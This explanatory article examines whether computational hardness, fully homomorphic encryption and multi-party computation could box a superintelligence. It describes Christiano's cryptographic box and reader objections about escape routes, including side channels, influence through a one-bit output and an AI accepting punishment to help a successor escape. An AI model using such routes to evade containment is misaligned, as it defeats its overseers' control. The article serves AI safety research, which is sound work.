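# Can computational hardness guarantee the containment of a superintelligence?

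## What does it mean to say that an AI cannot compute something?

A problem is computationally hard if solving it would take more time or memory than any computer could provide in practice. Modern encryption depends on such problems. Someone with the key can decrypt a message quickly, but anyone without it would have to solve a problem for which nobody knows a fast method. Some AI safety proposals would use computational hardness to contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, so that it affects the world only through channels its operators control. In one version, encryption confines the AI, which could act freely outside only by decrypting something without the key.

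A hardness-based guarantee is a safety claim of the form "the AI cannot do harm unless it computes f, and it cannot compute f". The second half usually rests on a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that no feasible algorithm (step-by-step procedure) solves a given problem.

*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay from the venture capital firm Pebblebed, argues that engineers who want obstacles around an AI should make them out of hard problems, which could be used to build "boxes that no intelligence can escape". Its reasoning is that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", because the word has no technical definition, while hardness has one that applies to every possible program. The author grants that the central conjecture of the field is unproved and does not claim to have worked out how cryptography corresponds to AI safety. How far the argument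 goes depends on what "cannot compute" means, since the phrase covers several claims of very different strength.

### Impossible, or only too slow

Some problems are uncomputable, which means that no computer can solve them, however clever it is or however long it runs. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would settle the truth of any mathematical statement. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can even sort statements into those that a given formal system proves, disproves or leaves undecided. A few arguments about containment start from theorems of this kind, but the security of encryption does not depend on them.

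Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains the difference with a variant of Hilbert's problem that Kurt Gödel described to John von Neumann in a 1956 letter. The task is only to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This variant is computable, because a computer can run through all 2^n strings of n bits and check whether any of them encodes a valid proof. But it is infeasible, because with n at 1,000 the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search ends.

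Breaking an ordinary cipher is a problem of this second sort. The number of keys is finite, so a machine with unlimited time could try them all. Saying that an AI cannot decrypt a file means that decryption would take more computing resources than the AI has, and mathematicians have found claims of this kind much harder to prove than claims that a problem cannot be solved at all.

### Cost as a function of size

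Complexity theorists study how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of its input. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n^2 steps, or about 10,000 for 100-digit numbers. An algorithm that tries every string of n bits takes 2^n steps, which is about 10^30 for n = 100. Researchers generally call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in n, such as n^2 or n^5, and inefficient if its running time grows exponentially.

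Treating polynomial time as efficient is a convention, and Aaronson gives the obvious counterexample. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps would be faster than one that takes n^10000. At n = 1,000,000, the first number is about 1.01 and the second is a 1 followed by 60,000 zeros. He defends the convention by saying that polynomial algorithms have turned out to be fast in practice often enough for theorists to trust it. Which problems count as efficiently solvable also hardly depends on the details of the machine.

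An algorithm that solves a problem shows that the problem needs no more computation than the algorithm uses. To say that the problem is hard is to claim that every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, needs at least a certain amount. According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a proof would have to show that every possible setting of a neural network's weights fails at the problem, and then rule out the infinitely many other efficient programs. This is why almost all the hardness that cryptography relies on is assumed rather than proven.

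### Five classes of problem

Theorists sort problems into classes by the resources they need. Five of these classes matter for containment, and all five consist of yes-or-no questions.

- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard the solution may be to find.
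- BPP contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it may flip coins and may err with a probability of at most one third.
- BQP contains the problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with the same allowance for error.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

(An error rate of one third sounds bad, but repeating the run and taking the majority answer makes it as small as anyone likes.)

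P lies inside each of the other four, and all of them lie inside PSPACE, but theorists have proved surprisingly little else about how these classes differ. Whether coin flips help at all is an open question, according to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026). Most computer scientists believe that P and BPP are equal, largely because Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved that they are equal if certain exponential-time problems need exponentially large circuits. If the majority is right, an AI gains little by adding randomness to its algorithms. Quantum computers are a more serious worry, though no one has proved that BQP is larger than BPP. Jacobs and Mehraban (2024), in *The Space Just Above One Clean Qubit*, point out that proving BPP and BQP differ, without relying on an unproved assumption, would also prove P ≠ PSPACE. Both classes lie between P and PSPACE,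 so if they differ, P and PSPACE must differ too.

### Reductions, and the question of P and NP

Fortnow's example of an NP problem is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than going through all groups of 300, and there are far too many of those.

Theorists compare such problems using reductions. A reduction translates each instance of problem A into an instance of problem B, so that anyone who can solve B can also solve A. If the translation is fast, B is at least as hard as A. Some NP problems are NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP reduces to them. The friendship problem is one, and so are suitably generalized versions of Sudoku and the travelling salesman problem. A fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and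 P would equal NP. Cryptographers use reductions to prove that anyone who breaks a certain scheme could also solve a certain problem believed to be hard. The scheme's security then depends on that problem, which may still turn out to be easy.

Nearly all specialists think that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about how close a proof is. In November 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture about circuits that can only add and multiply. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP had fallen from 97 to 95 percent when AI refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and it rose to 96 percent after the VP ≠ VNP proof (Aaronson 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). A day after that post, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow expects none in his lifetime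 "by man or machine", and he has argued that the algebraic result supplies no technique for handling computation in general.

Whether P = NP matters less for containment than one might expect. If P = NP, the algorithm that proves it might still be too slow for anyone to run. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, makes this point in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), saying that almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. If P ≠ NP, Fortnow notes, software could still solve the cases people care about. The particular problem behind a particular lock might also still be easy. For example, much of the internet's traffic is protected by the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but factoring is probably not NP-complete, so it could turn out to be easy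 without every problem in NP being easy. Aaronson expects both a proof that P ≠ NP and new algorithms that break encryption now in use, and he sees no conflict between the two.

The Pebblebed essay conflates these ideas. It says that a proof of P = NP would break all practical cryptography, which is roughly right if the algorithm is fast. But a box depends on the converse, that P ≠ NP would keep the cryptography safe, and nobody has shown that.

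### Hard somewhere, or hard nearly everywhere

P and NP classify problems by their worst cases. A problem is outside P if every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare. A cryptographic lock needs more than this, because its maker picks a key at random and needs almost every pick to give a hard problem. For example, finding a factor is easy for half of all whole numbers, because they are even. Cryptographers avoid the easy cases by multiplying two large random primes, but they still have to assume that factoring these products is hard on average.

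Ordinary encryption depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute on every input but hard to reverse when someone picks the input at random and reveals only the output. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. No function has been proven to be one-way, because such a proof would also prove P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. Even a proof that P ≠ NP is not known to imply that one-way functions exist, so every NP-complete problem could have hard instances while no ordinary encryption is safe.

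Theorists have shown that a few problems are as hard on average as in the worst case. One, according to Aaronson's 2011 essay, is the discrete logarithm, the task of recovering an exponent in clock arithmetic. A method that solves typical instances of it would solve all of them. Aaronson listed as a major open question whether any NP-complete problem has this property. He also reported that almost all complexity theorists believe that some NP problems are hard on average. That belief is reasonable, but it is an additional assumption beyond P ≠ NP.

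### What a 128-bit key guarantees

All the statements so far about polynomial and exponential growth are asymptotic. They describe how the computation required rises as inputs grow without limit. They logically imply nothing about any particular input size, and an actual lock has a fixed size. Engineers therefore use concrete security, the estimated number of operations that the best known attack needs at the key size in use.

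A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. An AI with enough hardware to test 10^18 keys per second would need 3.4 × 10^20 seconds to test them all. That is about 10^13 years, several hundred times the present age of the universe. On average, the AI would find the right key halfway through, after about 5 × 10^12 years. Hardware a million times faster would still need about ten million years to test every key.

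Numbers like these bound only attacks that work by guessing keys, so they make the case for hardness-based containment look stronger than it is. In a newspaper cryptogram, for example, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × ... × 1 possible keys, about 4 × 10^26, and the imaginary machine above would need almost thirteen years to try them all. But a reader with a pencil can solve the puzzle over breakfast without searching through the keys. The substitution preserves letter frequencies, which helps the reader identify common letters like E and rare ones like Q.

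Better methods have also made serious problems easier, though less dramatically. Factoring an n-digit number by trying every divisor takes roughly 2^n steps. Aaronson reports that the best method with a proven running time takes about 2^√n steps, and the best method in practice takes about 2 to the power of the cube root of n. At n = 1,000, those exponents are 1,000, about 32 and 10. The formulas leave out constants and smaller factors, so they show a trend rather than actual step counts, but the drop for the same number is enormous.

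AI has begun to find improvements of this type. AES is the most widely used symmetric cipher, meaning that it uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview found a new way to attack a version with fewer rounds, which eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* specifies as seven. The attack affects no system in use and does not break the full cipher. But the seven-round version has as many keys as the full cipher, so the number of keys did not indicate that the attack was possible. Basu and Sabin write that, as of late November 2026, AI had not publicly shown that it could break any widely used modern encryption.

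Even pure guessing takes fewer steps on a quantum computer. Grover's algorithm, which searches without any clues, needs only about the square root of the usual number. For a 128-bit key that is 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19 steps, which would take less than twenty seconds at the example's 10^18 steps a second. No quantum computer comes anywhere near that speed. At a million steps a second, a single machine would need more than half a million years, and extra machines would help much less than they do with ordinary guessing because Grover's steps have to follow one another. The defence is also easy, since a 256-bit key brings the quantum search back up to about 2^128 steps.

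### Security that does not depend on effort

One kind of encryption, the one-time pad, doesn't rely on computational hardness. It combines each letter of a message with a random letter from a key as long as the message. If an attacker intercepts three encrypted letters and tries every key, one key will produce YES, another will produce RUN, and together the keys will produce every possible three-letter string, with no hint about which one the sender wrote. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a message encrypted this way reveals nothing about its content except its length. This is called information-theoretic security, and it holds however much computing power the attacker has.

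Ordinary encryption gives only computational security. When a long message is encrypted with a 128-bit key, normally only one possible key decrypts it to something that makes sense. The encrypted text therefore already determines the message, and only the computation needed to find it protects the secret. People accept this because the one-time pad is so inconvenient. Its key must be truly random, secret, never reused, and as long as everything it will ever protect.

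### The five conditions

A hardness-based guarantee holds only if all of the following are true.

1. The problem is hard. No feasible algorithm solves it, including those that nobody has yet discovered.
2. It is hard at this size and for these instances. Exponential growth in the limit does not protect a key that is too short, or one from an easy family.
3. It is hard for every machine the AI can reach, quantum computers included.
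4. The AI must solve it to do the harm. If the AI can talk an operator into handing over the key, or can do damage through the answers it is allowed to give, the strength of the cipher is irrelevant.
5. The built system matches the mathematical model. A proof about an ideal cipher does not cover a program that leaves a copy of the key in readable memory.

The Pebblebed essay is mostly about the hardness of the problem itself, and it argues that intractability results "don't care how smart they are". That is true of a theorem, since a proof that no fast algorithm exists would apply to a superintelligence as much as to a student. A hardness assumption gives a weaker guarantee, because much of the evidence for it is that capable people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the searchers were. It is weakest against a strong optimizer, an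 adversary that is better than people at searching for new algorithms and for the weakest point of a system.

Aaronson has proposed what he calls the NP Hardness Assumption, the assumption that no physical means exists to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. It covers quantum computers and any other machine the laws of physics allow. It is stronger than P ≠ NP, and both are unproved. It applies to NP-complete problems, but the problems behind most deployed encryption are not known to be NP-complete.

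Information-theoretic security would remove the need for any assumption about algorithms, key sizes or machines. It would not stop the AI from bypassing the lock or exploiting a faulty implementation.

All five conditions must hold at once, so confidence that they all do should be lower than confidence in any one of them. If each has a 95 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold could be as low as 75 percent, and is about 77 percent if they are independent. An engineer can easily make the key-size condition more likely to hold by lengthening the key, but this doesn't change the chance that the AI finds a way around the lock.

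## How would encryption keep an AI in a box?

The clearest published design for such a lock is in Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). Christiano imagines a self-improving AI called Hal. Its operators can't tell whether Hal is safe to run, but they want to use it because it might be clever enough to design a successor that is provably safe. He argues that unplugging the network cable isn't enough, because every computer gives off heat and radio waves, and it is hard to know what a superintelligence could do with them. He proposes running Hal in encrypted form, so that neither the machine running it nor anyone watching that machine could decrypt what Hal was computing.

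### Adding two numbers without reading them

A computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer run a program on data it cannot read, and the result is also encrypted. Craig Gentry constructed the first such scheme in 2009.

Adding two numbers shows how this can work. Université Grenoble Alpes' *NTC Final exam* (2015) describes a scheme for single bits, which needs only a small change to handle digits. Suppose Alice's secret key is 123, and she does all her arithmetic on a clock with 1,009 hours, so 0 comes after 1,008. To encrypt a digit, she picks a random number, multiplies it by the key, and adds the digit and some noise, a small random multiple of 10. The ciphertext consists of the random number and the total.

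| Digit | Random number | Random number × key, on the clock | Noise | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57 | 957 | 20 | (57, 980) |
| 4 | 400 | 768 | 10 | (400, 782) |

Bob doesn't know the key. He adds the first parts of the two ciphertexts, 57 and 400, to get 457. He then adds the second parts, 980 and 782, to get 1,762, which is 753 on the clock. He sends back (457, 753). Alice multiplies 457 by her key, which gives 716 on the clock, and subtracts this from 753 to get 37. The last digit, 7, is the answer, and the remaining 30 is the noise from both ciphertexts. Bob has computed 3 + 4 without learning either number or their sum.

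In this toy version, Bob could try all 1,009 keys. A real key is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each ciphertext gives one equation about the whole list. Ordinary algebra would recover the list from enough exact equations, but the noise makes every equation slightly wrong, and nobody knows a fast way to find the key from such equations. Cryptographers call this problem Learning With Errors (LWE).

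Noise also limits how much Bob can compute. It grows with each addition and much faster with each multiplication, and once it gets too large for the clock, Alice reads off the wrong digit. Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, gives Bob an encrypted copy of the key. Bob uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption, which turns a noisy ciphertext into a less noisy one for the same message. Bootstrapping is slow, but it removes the limit. Any program can be broken down into additions and multiplications of single bits, so with bootstrapping Bob can run any program under encryption, including an AI.

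### The protocol

Christiano's operators would go through five steps.

1. They generate a pair of keys. The host, the machine that will run Hal, gets the public key, which is enough to encrypt and to compute. The secret key, which decrypts, stays somewhere else.
2. They encrypt Hal's source code and whatever information Hal is to study. The host runs Hal without decrypting anything.
3. Hal writes its answer to an output channel that is also encrypted, and the operators delete Hal.
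4. The host runs a checking program on the encrypted answer, to see whether it contains the code of a new AI that is certifiably safe. The operators decrypt a single bit, yes or no.
5. If the bit is no, they decrypt nothing more. If it is yes, the host runs the new AI, still encrypted, and the operators decrypt only what that AI outputs.

To pass the check, Hal has to supply code that the checker can verify automatically, for example code with a proof of safety attached. The operators never read anything Hal writes.

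Homomorphic encryption hides data, and it can hide Hal's code because a program is data too. Christiano gave this explanation when several readers objected that Hal is a program. The host runs a publicly known interpreter (a program that executes other programs) with Hal's encrypted code as input. The host learns how long the code is and how long it ran.

A later commenter suggested that Hal might signal to the outside by alternating pauses with long and short computations, like Morse code. Christiano answered that an encrypted program cannot pause. The host cannot read the value that would make it stop, so it performs the same operations whatever Hal is thinking. This also makes the method slow, because the host has to work through both branches of every decision and cannot skip the parts of memory that Hal isn't using. One reader calculated that, with 500 megabytes of memory, being unable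 to skip unused memory could alone make a program 500 million times slower, though Christiano thought that programs written in a more suitable style would avoid most of this slowdown.

### What Hal is assumed unable to do

The security of the box depends on an encryption scheme in which no feasible computation can, without the secret key, tell an encryption of one message from an encryption of another of the same length.

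Suppose running Hal did affect the outside world. For example, a radio near the host might pick up a pattern that it would not pick up if the host were running an encrypted weather simulation of the same size. The radio would then be a test that distinguishes encrypted Hal from an encrypted weather simulation, but the property rules out any feasible test of this kind. So either Hal has no effect that anyone could feasibly detect, or the encryption is broken. In terms of a hardness-based guarantee, f is the task of telling the two ciphertexts apart, and the guarantee has to hold against Hal and everything around the host combined.

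Hal could affect the world only if the encryption were broken, and even a break might not be enough, because Hal never sees the ciphertexts in which the host stores its thoughts. One reader asked whether an AI that knew the public key could search for thoughts whose encrypted form made a useful pattern. Christiano answered that encryption uses fresh random numbers that Hal doesn't know, so it can't predict what any thought will look like once encrypted.

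The property is not proven. Gentry derived it from the assumption that a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, is hard. Modern schemes mostly use LWE or its faster relative Ring-LWE, a structured lattice problem. The structure saves a lot of space. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for running language models under encryption, uses lists of 65,536 numbers. Without structure, 65,536 equations with 65,536 random coefficients each would take over four billion coefficients, but Ring-LWE generates them all from a single list of 65,536. The structure might also help an attacker. In 2026, AI found a new attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that relies on a different structured lattice problem.

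Bootstrapping normally requires the host to hold the secret key encrypted under that same key. The operators also have to assume that this encrypted key reveals nothing secret, an assumption called circular security that nobody has derived from LWE.

If lattice-based encryption were broken, switching to an unrelated problem would also be difficult. Brakerski (2012) proved in *When Homomorphism Becomes a Liability* that an encryption scheme cannot support general computation if its decryption procedure is too simple. This rules out building FHE from the known schemes based on one of the main alternatives, the difficulty of decoding messages in which a small share of the bits are wrong.

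The standard security definition also covers only an attacker who sees nothing but ciphertexts, whereas the operators of a box would decrypt something and act on it. According to *The pitfalls of Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a 2024 Black Alps conference talk, Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed in 2021 that the standard definition does not always protect schemes that compute with approximate numbers. Other researchers soon found that all the mainstream lattice schemes can be vulnerable to the same attack. Language models run under encryption mostly use CKKS, an approximate scheme. A stronger definition exists, but in 2024 researchers still disagreed about how to meet it efficiently.

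Christiano's guarantee also requires that Hal be "sufficiently isolated" from the secret key. The machine that holds the key might leak it through radiation, and a powerful AI with enough sensor data might recover it. He suggested destroying the key and keeping only a limited version that could decrypt nothing but a legitimate final output, but he had no way to build one and thought it might need quantum mechanics. He later wrote that indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but hides how it works, would now be the more natural tool, though even slower.

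### Objections from the original readers

The most obvious objection was that people have broken ciphers throughout history, and a superintelligence would be better at it. Christiano replied that most failures come from faults in the software around the cipher, and that his box needs very little of that software. This is a strength of the design, because the security argument assumes the host is hostile, so the host can leak, crash or have bugs without helping Hal. Only the small machine that handles the secret key has to work properly.

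He was less convincing on the cipher itself. He argued that greater intelligence would not help an AI get out unless the proof contained an error, physics held a surprise, quantum computers turned out to solve the underlying problem, or an attack was faster than expected. But his argument depends on a hardness assumption, and people's failure to solve the lattice problem is little evidence that Hal would fail too. Secure homomorphic encryption, like ordinary encryption, can exist only if P ≠ NP. One commenter estimated about a 75 percent chance that a provably secure version exists if P ≠ NP.

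Someone else asked how Christiano knew that the AI was not a quantum one. He answered that he would be running it on a classical computer, and that even on quantum hardware the measurements involved in Gentry's scheme would destroy any quantum computation inside. This rules out quantum computation by Hal inside the box, but someone outside could still try to use a quantum computer to read Hal's output or copy its code. The encryption can withstand that only if the lattice problem is hard for quantum computers too, which cryptographers believe but have not proven.

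Most of the thread was about the output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, thought it very unlikely that people who still couldn't build a safe AI themselves would ever be able to verify the safety of a mind built by a hostile superintelligence. He hoped for proofs that would follow a system built by trusted people as it modified itself, and these would not work on a finished AI from a hostile source. Christiano agreed that the weak point of the scheme was the safety test, not the encryption. He suggested easier uses, such as problems with a single, checkable answer.

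Other readers noticed that Hal could gain something by refusing to answer. If the box returns "no", the operators may try again with a similar AI and more computing power, and that AI would be more likely to share Hal's goals than a safe successor would. So even a one-bit output gives Hal some influence outside the box, though very little.

Christiano tried to use such a narrow channel in a sequel, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). A filter would show the operators only whether the AI had found a valid solution, and always after exactly ten minutes, so that the timing carried no message. To extract a mathematical proof, the operators would ask one AI after another whether a proof of a given length exists, then whether one exists that begins with 0, and so on. This takes about two questions per bit. A cleverer method takes around 80 questions for a proof of a trillion symbols.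 The operators end up with the alphabetically first proof of the shortest length, so the AI can't hide a message by choosing among valid proofs.

Encryption can restrict each AI's output to one bit, but it can't ensure that the AI answers truthfully, and the procedure works only if each AI answers "yes" whenever it can. Christiano wanted to ensure this with rewards and punishments, but readers objected that an AI might accept its punishment to help a later one escape. He added a note to the post conceding that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

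### How slow is it?

In 2010 Christiano guessed that a program might run a couple of billion times slower under the encryption then available, even on dedicated hardware. He hoped that a serious effort could reduce the slowdown to a factor of about 100. *The Future of Fully Homomorphic Encryption System* (2025) puts the slowdown on ordinary processors at a factor of more than 100,000.

Much of the slowdown comes from the size of the encrypted data. With the settings in *Cachemir*, a full-size ciphertext takes up about 29 megabytes and holds at most 32,768 numbers. Unencrypted, the same numbers would fit in 64 kilobytes at the usual precision for AI, so encryption makes them more than 400 times larger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rosemary* that leading FHE systems spend 71 to 85 percent of their time moving data between storage and processors.

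Researchers have nevertheless begun to run language models this way. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran a 128-token prompt (a token is a word or part of a word) through all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, a small 2024 model with eight billion parameters, on a single Nvidia H100 AI chip. Generating text is harder because the model has to run again for each new token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) reports the first system to run the whole generation loop under CKKS on a GPU server. With GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, the system cut the time per generated token from 4,715 seconds to 544. Processing the prompt took another 4,630 seconds. At 544 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take more than three days. For Llama-3-8B with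 a very short context, bootstrapping alone is projected to take 0.44 hours per token.

An H100 normally produces a GPT-2 token in a few milliseconds, so taking 544 seconds is a slowdown of roughly 100,000 times. The comparison is worse for training. A GPT-2 token takes about 250 million arithmetic operations, and a fully occupied H100 could do about 5 × 10^17 in 544 seconds. That is two billion times as many, which happens to match Christiano's original guess. This figure is only a rough upper estimate, because real training runs don't reach a chip's top speed and an encrypted system could recover some of the difference by processing many texts at once.

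Even the lower figure is far too high for training. At a slowdown of 100,000, a three-month training run would take 25,000 years on the same hardware. Buying more hardware doesn't help much. *FHE can't save us* (2024), a post on the practical costs of cryptographic boxes, puts the price of training a leading model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, an estimate that is now dated. Multiplying $100 million by 100,000 gives $10 trillion, close to a tenth of the world's yearly economic output.

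Training matters because operators who encrypted only the finished AI would already have run it many times outside the box while training it. Christiano's Hal was written rather than trained, and it needed only a couple of hours to run. At a slowdown of 100,000, two hours becomes about 23 years. Better hardware might make that bearable. Wang and colleagues designed a system that computes inside the storage device, with an average speedup of 186 times over ordinary CPU and GPU implementations and 3.7 times over earlier specialised hardware. If the full 186-fold speedup applied here, the 23 years would shrink to about 45 days, but the three-month training run would still take well over a century.

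A box would require more computation than these experiments. Encrypted inference is designed to hide a customer's prompt from a company that knows its own model. A box would also have to hide the model, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a known one. Frontier models are also far larger than Llama-3-8B. *TurboFHE* (2026) automatically divides encrypted inference among several GPUs, but the total amount of work stays mostly the same. In the text-generation experiments, using two or four chips reduced the time by 11 to 13 percent on another small model. The encrypted model also did not always choose the same token as the original, because FHE replaces some of the model's functions with approximations.

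*FHE can't save us* puts the overhead of FHE at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 and concludes that cryptographic boxing is practically infeasible. The 2026 figures support this conclusion for training. But *FHE can't save us* also estimates that the computation required doubles with each additional sequential operation. That can't be right for schemes that bootstrap, where computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations. If it doubled each time, nobody could have run all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B under FHE.

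The post's economic argument doesn't depend on that formula. Even a tenfold overhead would require a lab to spend ten times its training budget on a precaution that delays the product. Christiano later came to a similar view. In *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption*, he wrote that even a factor of 10 "seems like pushing it a whole lot". He expected widely used AI systems to cause serious trouble well before one in such a restrictive box could do anything transformative, and he favoured ordinary leak protections that cost orders of magnitude less. He still thinks the cryptography in his original post is fine but no longer endorses the idea.

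### A box with perfect secrecy

Christiano hoped in 2010 that someone might eventually prove a box secure without any hardness assumption, perhaps long before a proof of P ≠ NP. He later called unconditional security for FHE "wildly out of reach". In *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023), Lysandre Terrisse planned to get unconditional security from a scheme by Min Liang based on a quantum version of the one-time pad. The scheme needed a quantum computer, but it was supposed to provide information-theoretic security and make programs at most three times slower. Terrisse wanted to verify the finished box's security with a proof-checking program. He still thought there was about a 95 percent chance that a superintelligence could find a flaw in the box, even if thousands of cryptographers had approved it.

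Terrisse himself found a flaw within months. The party running the program could learn some of the bits that the scheme was supposed to hide. His fix worked for only a limited set of quantum operations, too few to run arbitrary programs.

In July 2026, Terrisse proposed a different method that runs on ordinary computers. *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* (Terrisse, 2026) replaces FHE with secure multi-party computation, which two groups of cryptographers invented in the 1980s. It splits the AI among three computers so that no single one holds any information about it. To hide the number 5, for example, the operator draws a random line that has height 5 at position 0, and gives each computer the line's height at a different position, such as 7, 9 and 11 at positions 1, 2 and 3. One height reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret has a line that passes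 through that height, but two heights determine the line. (Real systems do this arithmetic on a clock, as in Alice's scheme, so that every height is equally likely.) If a second line hides 4 with the heights 7, 10 and 13, each computer adds its own two numbers. The sums 14, 19 and 24 lie on a line that has height 9, which is 5 + 4, at position 0. Multiplication works similarly, but the computers have to exchange messages.

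Terrisse replaces FHE with multi-party computation, which is much faster and gives information-theoretic security. He ran the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation that can in principle carry out any computation, at about a third of its normal speed. *FHE can't save us* puts the overhead of multi-party computation at 100 times or more, but it adds the technique on top of FHE so that several countries could share control of the key. It warns that a single keyholder able to release a superintelligence could be as dangerous as a misaligned AI.

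Terrisse's method replaces the hardness assumption with a physical one. The secrecy holds only while nothing combines information from two of the computers, which might happen if radio signals from both reach the same receiver. He therefore recommends placing the machines at least a kilometre apart, possibly underground and inside metal cages that block radio waves, and warns that even this may not be enough. His demonstration kept all three shares on one computer, so its speed doesn't include the delay between distant machines. A signal takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, during which a 3-gigahertz processor runs through about 10,000 cycles. The computers can send many messages at once, but they must still wait whenever one multiplication depends on the result of another.

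Perfect secrecy also does not make the decrypted output safe to read. When a reader asked how many bits the operators could safely decrypt, Terrisse said that even 256, enough for 32 characters of text, would probably be too many if people examined them closely. He would not approve of building a superintelligence even if the operators planned to decrypt nothing.

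## Which other safety schemes depend on what an AI can or cannot compute?

Christiano's encrypted box works only if the AI cannot break the encryption. Most other schemes that borrow from complexity theory let the AI's answers out and check them. Some of these checks work even against an AI with unlimited computing power, while others fail if the AI can solve a particular hard problem. AI debate, where two AIs argue in front of a human judge, can also depend on how much each AI can compute relative to the other.

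### Checking a product without redoing it

Suppose an AI multiplies two matrices, A and B, each a table of numbers with n rows and n columns, and reports that the product is C. The standard method takes about n^3 multiplications, and the fastest known methods take more than n^2 steps. In 1979 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the answer in about n^2 steps.

The checker picks a list r of n random zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. If C is the true product, the two results always agree. If C is wrong, they disagree at least half the time.

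For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI reports 51 instead of 50. There are four possible choices of r.

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

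University of Washington's *Lecture 13* proves that no false product has a better chance of passing the check than this. Suppose C has a wrong entry in column j, and the checker has already picked every digit of r except the jth. That digit decides whether the wrong entry counts towards the total for its row. The two possible digits therefore give different discrepancies in that total, and at most one can be zero.

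Each further round at least halves the chance of a mistake, so the chance after k rounds is at most 2^-k, as Raskhodnikova (2022) notes in *Randomness in Computing*. After 40 rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong product is below 10^-12. For matrices with 10,000 rows, those 40 rounds take about 12 billion multiplications, while the school method takes a trillion.

The proof doesn't depend on how the AI produced C. A superintelligence with unlimited computing power has the same chance of passing off a false product as a student who guesses. The guarantee requires only that the AI commit to C before it learns r. If the AI knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put errors in the second column without being caught. Most programs generate their "random" numbers by a formula from a short seed, and an AI that could break the formula could predict r. The checker therefore needs a physical source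 of randomness to avoid relying on a hardness assumption again.

Course slides from Georgetown University describe a version that needs only one round. The checker picks one random number x and uses its powers x, x^2, ..., x^n as the list r. A false product passes only if two different polynomials of degree at most n agree at x, which happens for at most n values of x. If the checker picks x from a set a trillion times larger than n, a false product passes with probability at most 10^-12.

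### Interactive proofs and arguments

Freivalds' test is a simple case of an interactive proof, an exchange in which an untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with much less computing power that a claim is true. Completeness means that the verifier accepts true claims from an honest prover. Soundness means that it rejects false claims, except with a small, stated probability. In an interactive proof, soundness holds no matter how much computing power the prover has.

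Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation. One such problem is deciding who wins a generalized game of Go with a limited number of moves. A superintelligence that could solve this problem could convince someone with an ordinary computer that its answer was right, and would have only a tiny chance of convincing them of a wrong answer.

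An argument is a variant that uses fewer resources but is sound only against provers with limited computing power. In Joe Kilian's 1992 design, the prover writes out a long proof but sends the verifier only a short fingerprint of it. The verifier then asks to see a few randomly chosen parts of the proof. The fingerprint is meant to stop the prover from rewriting the proof after hearing the questions. But there are far more possible proofs than short fingerprints, so some different proofs must have the same fingerprint. The scheme assumes that the prover cannot find them.

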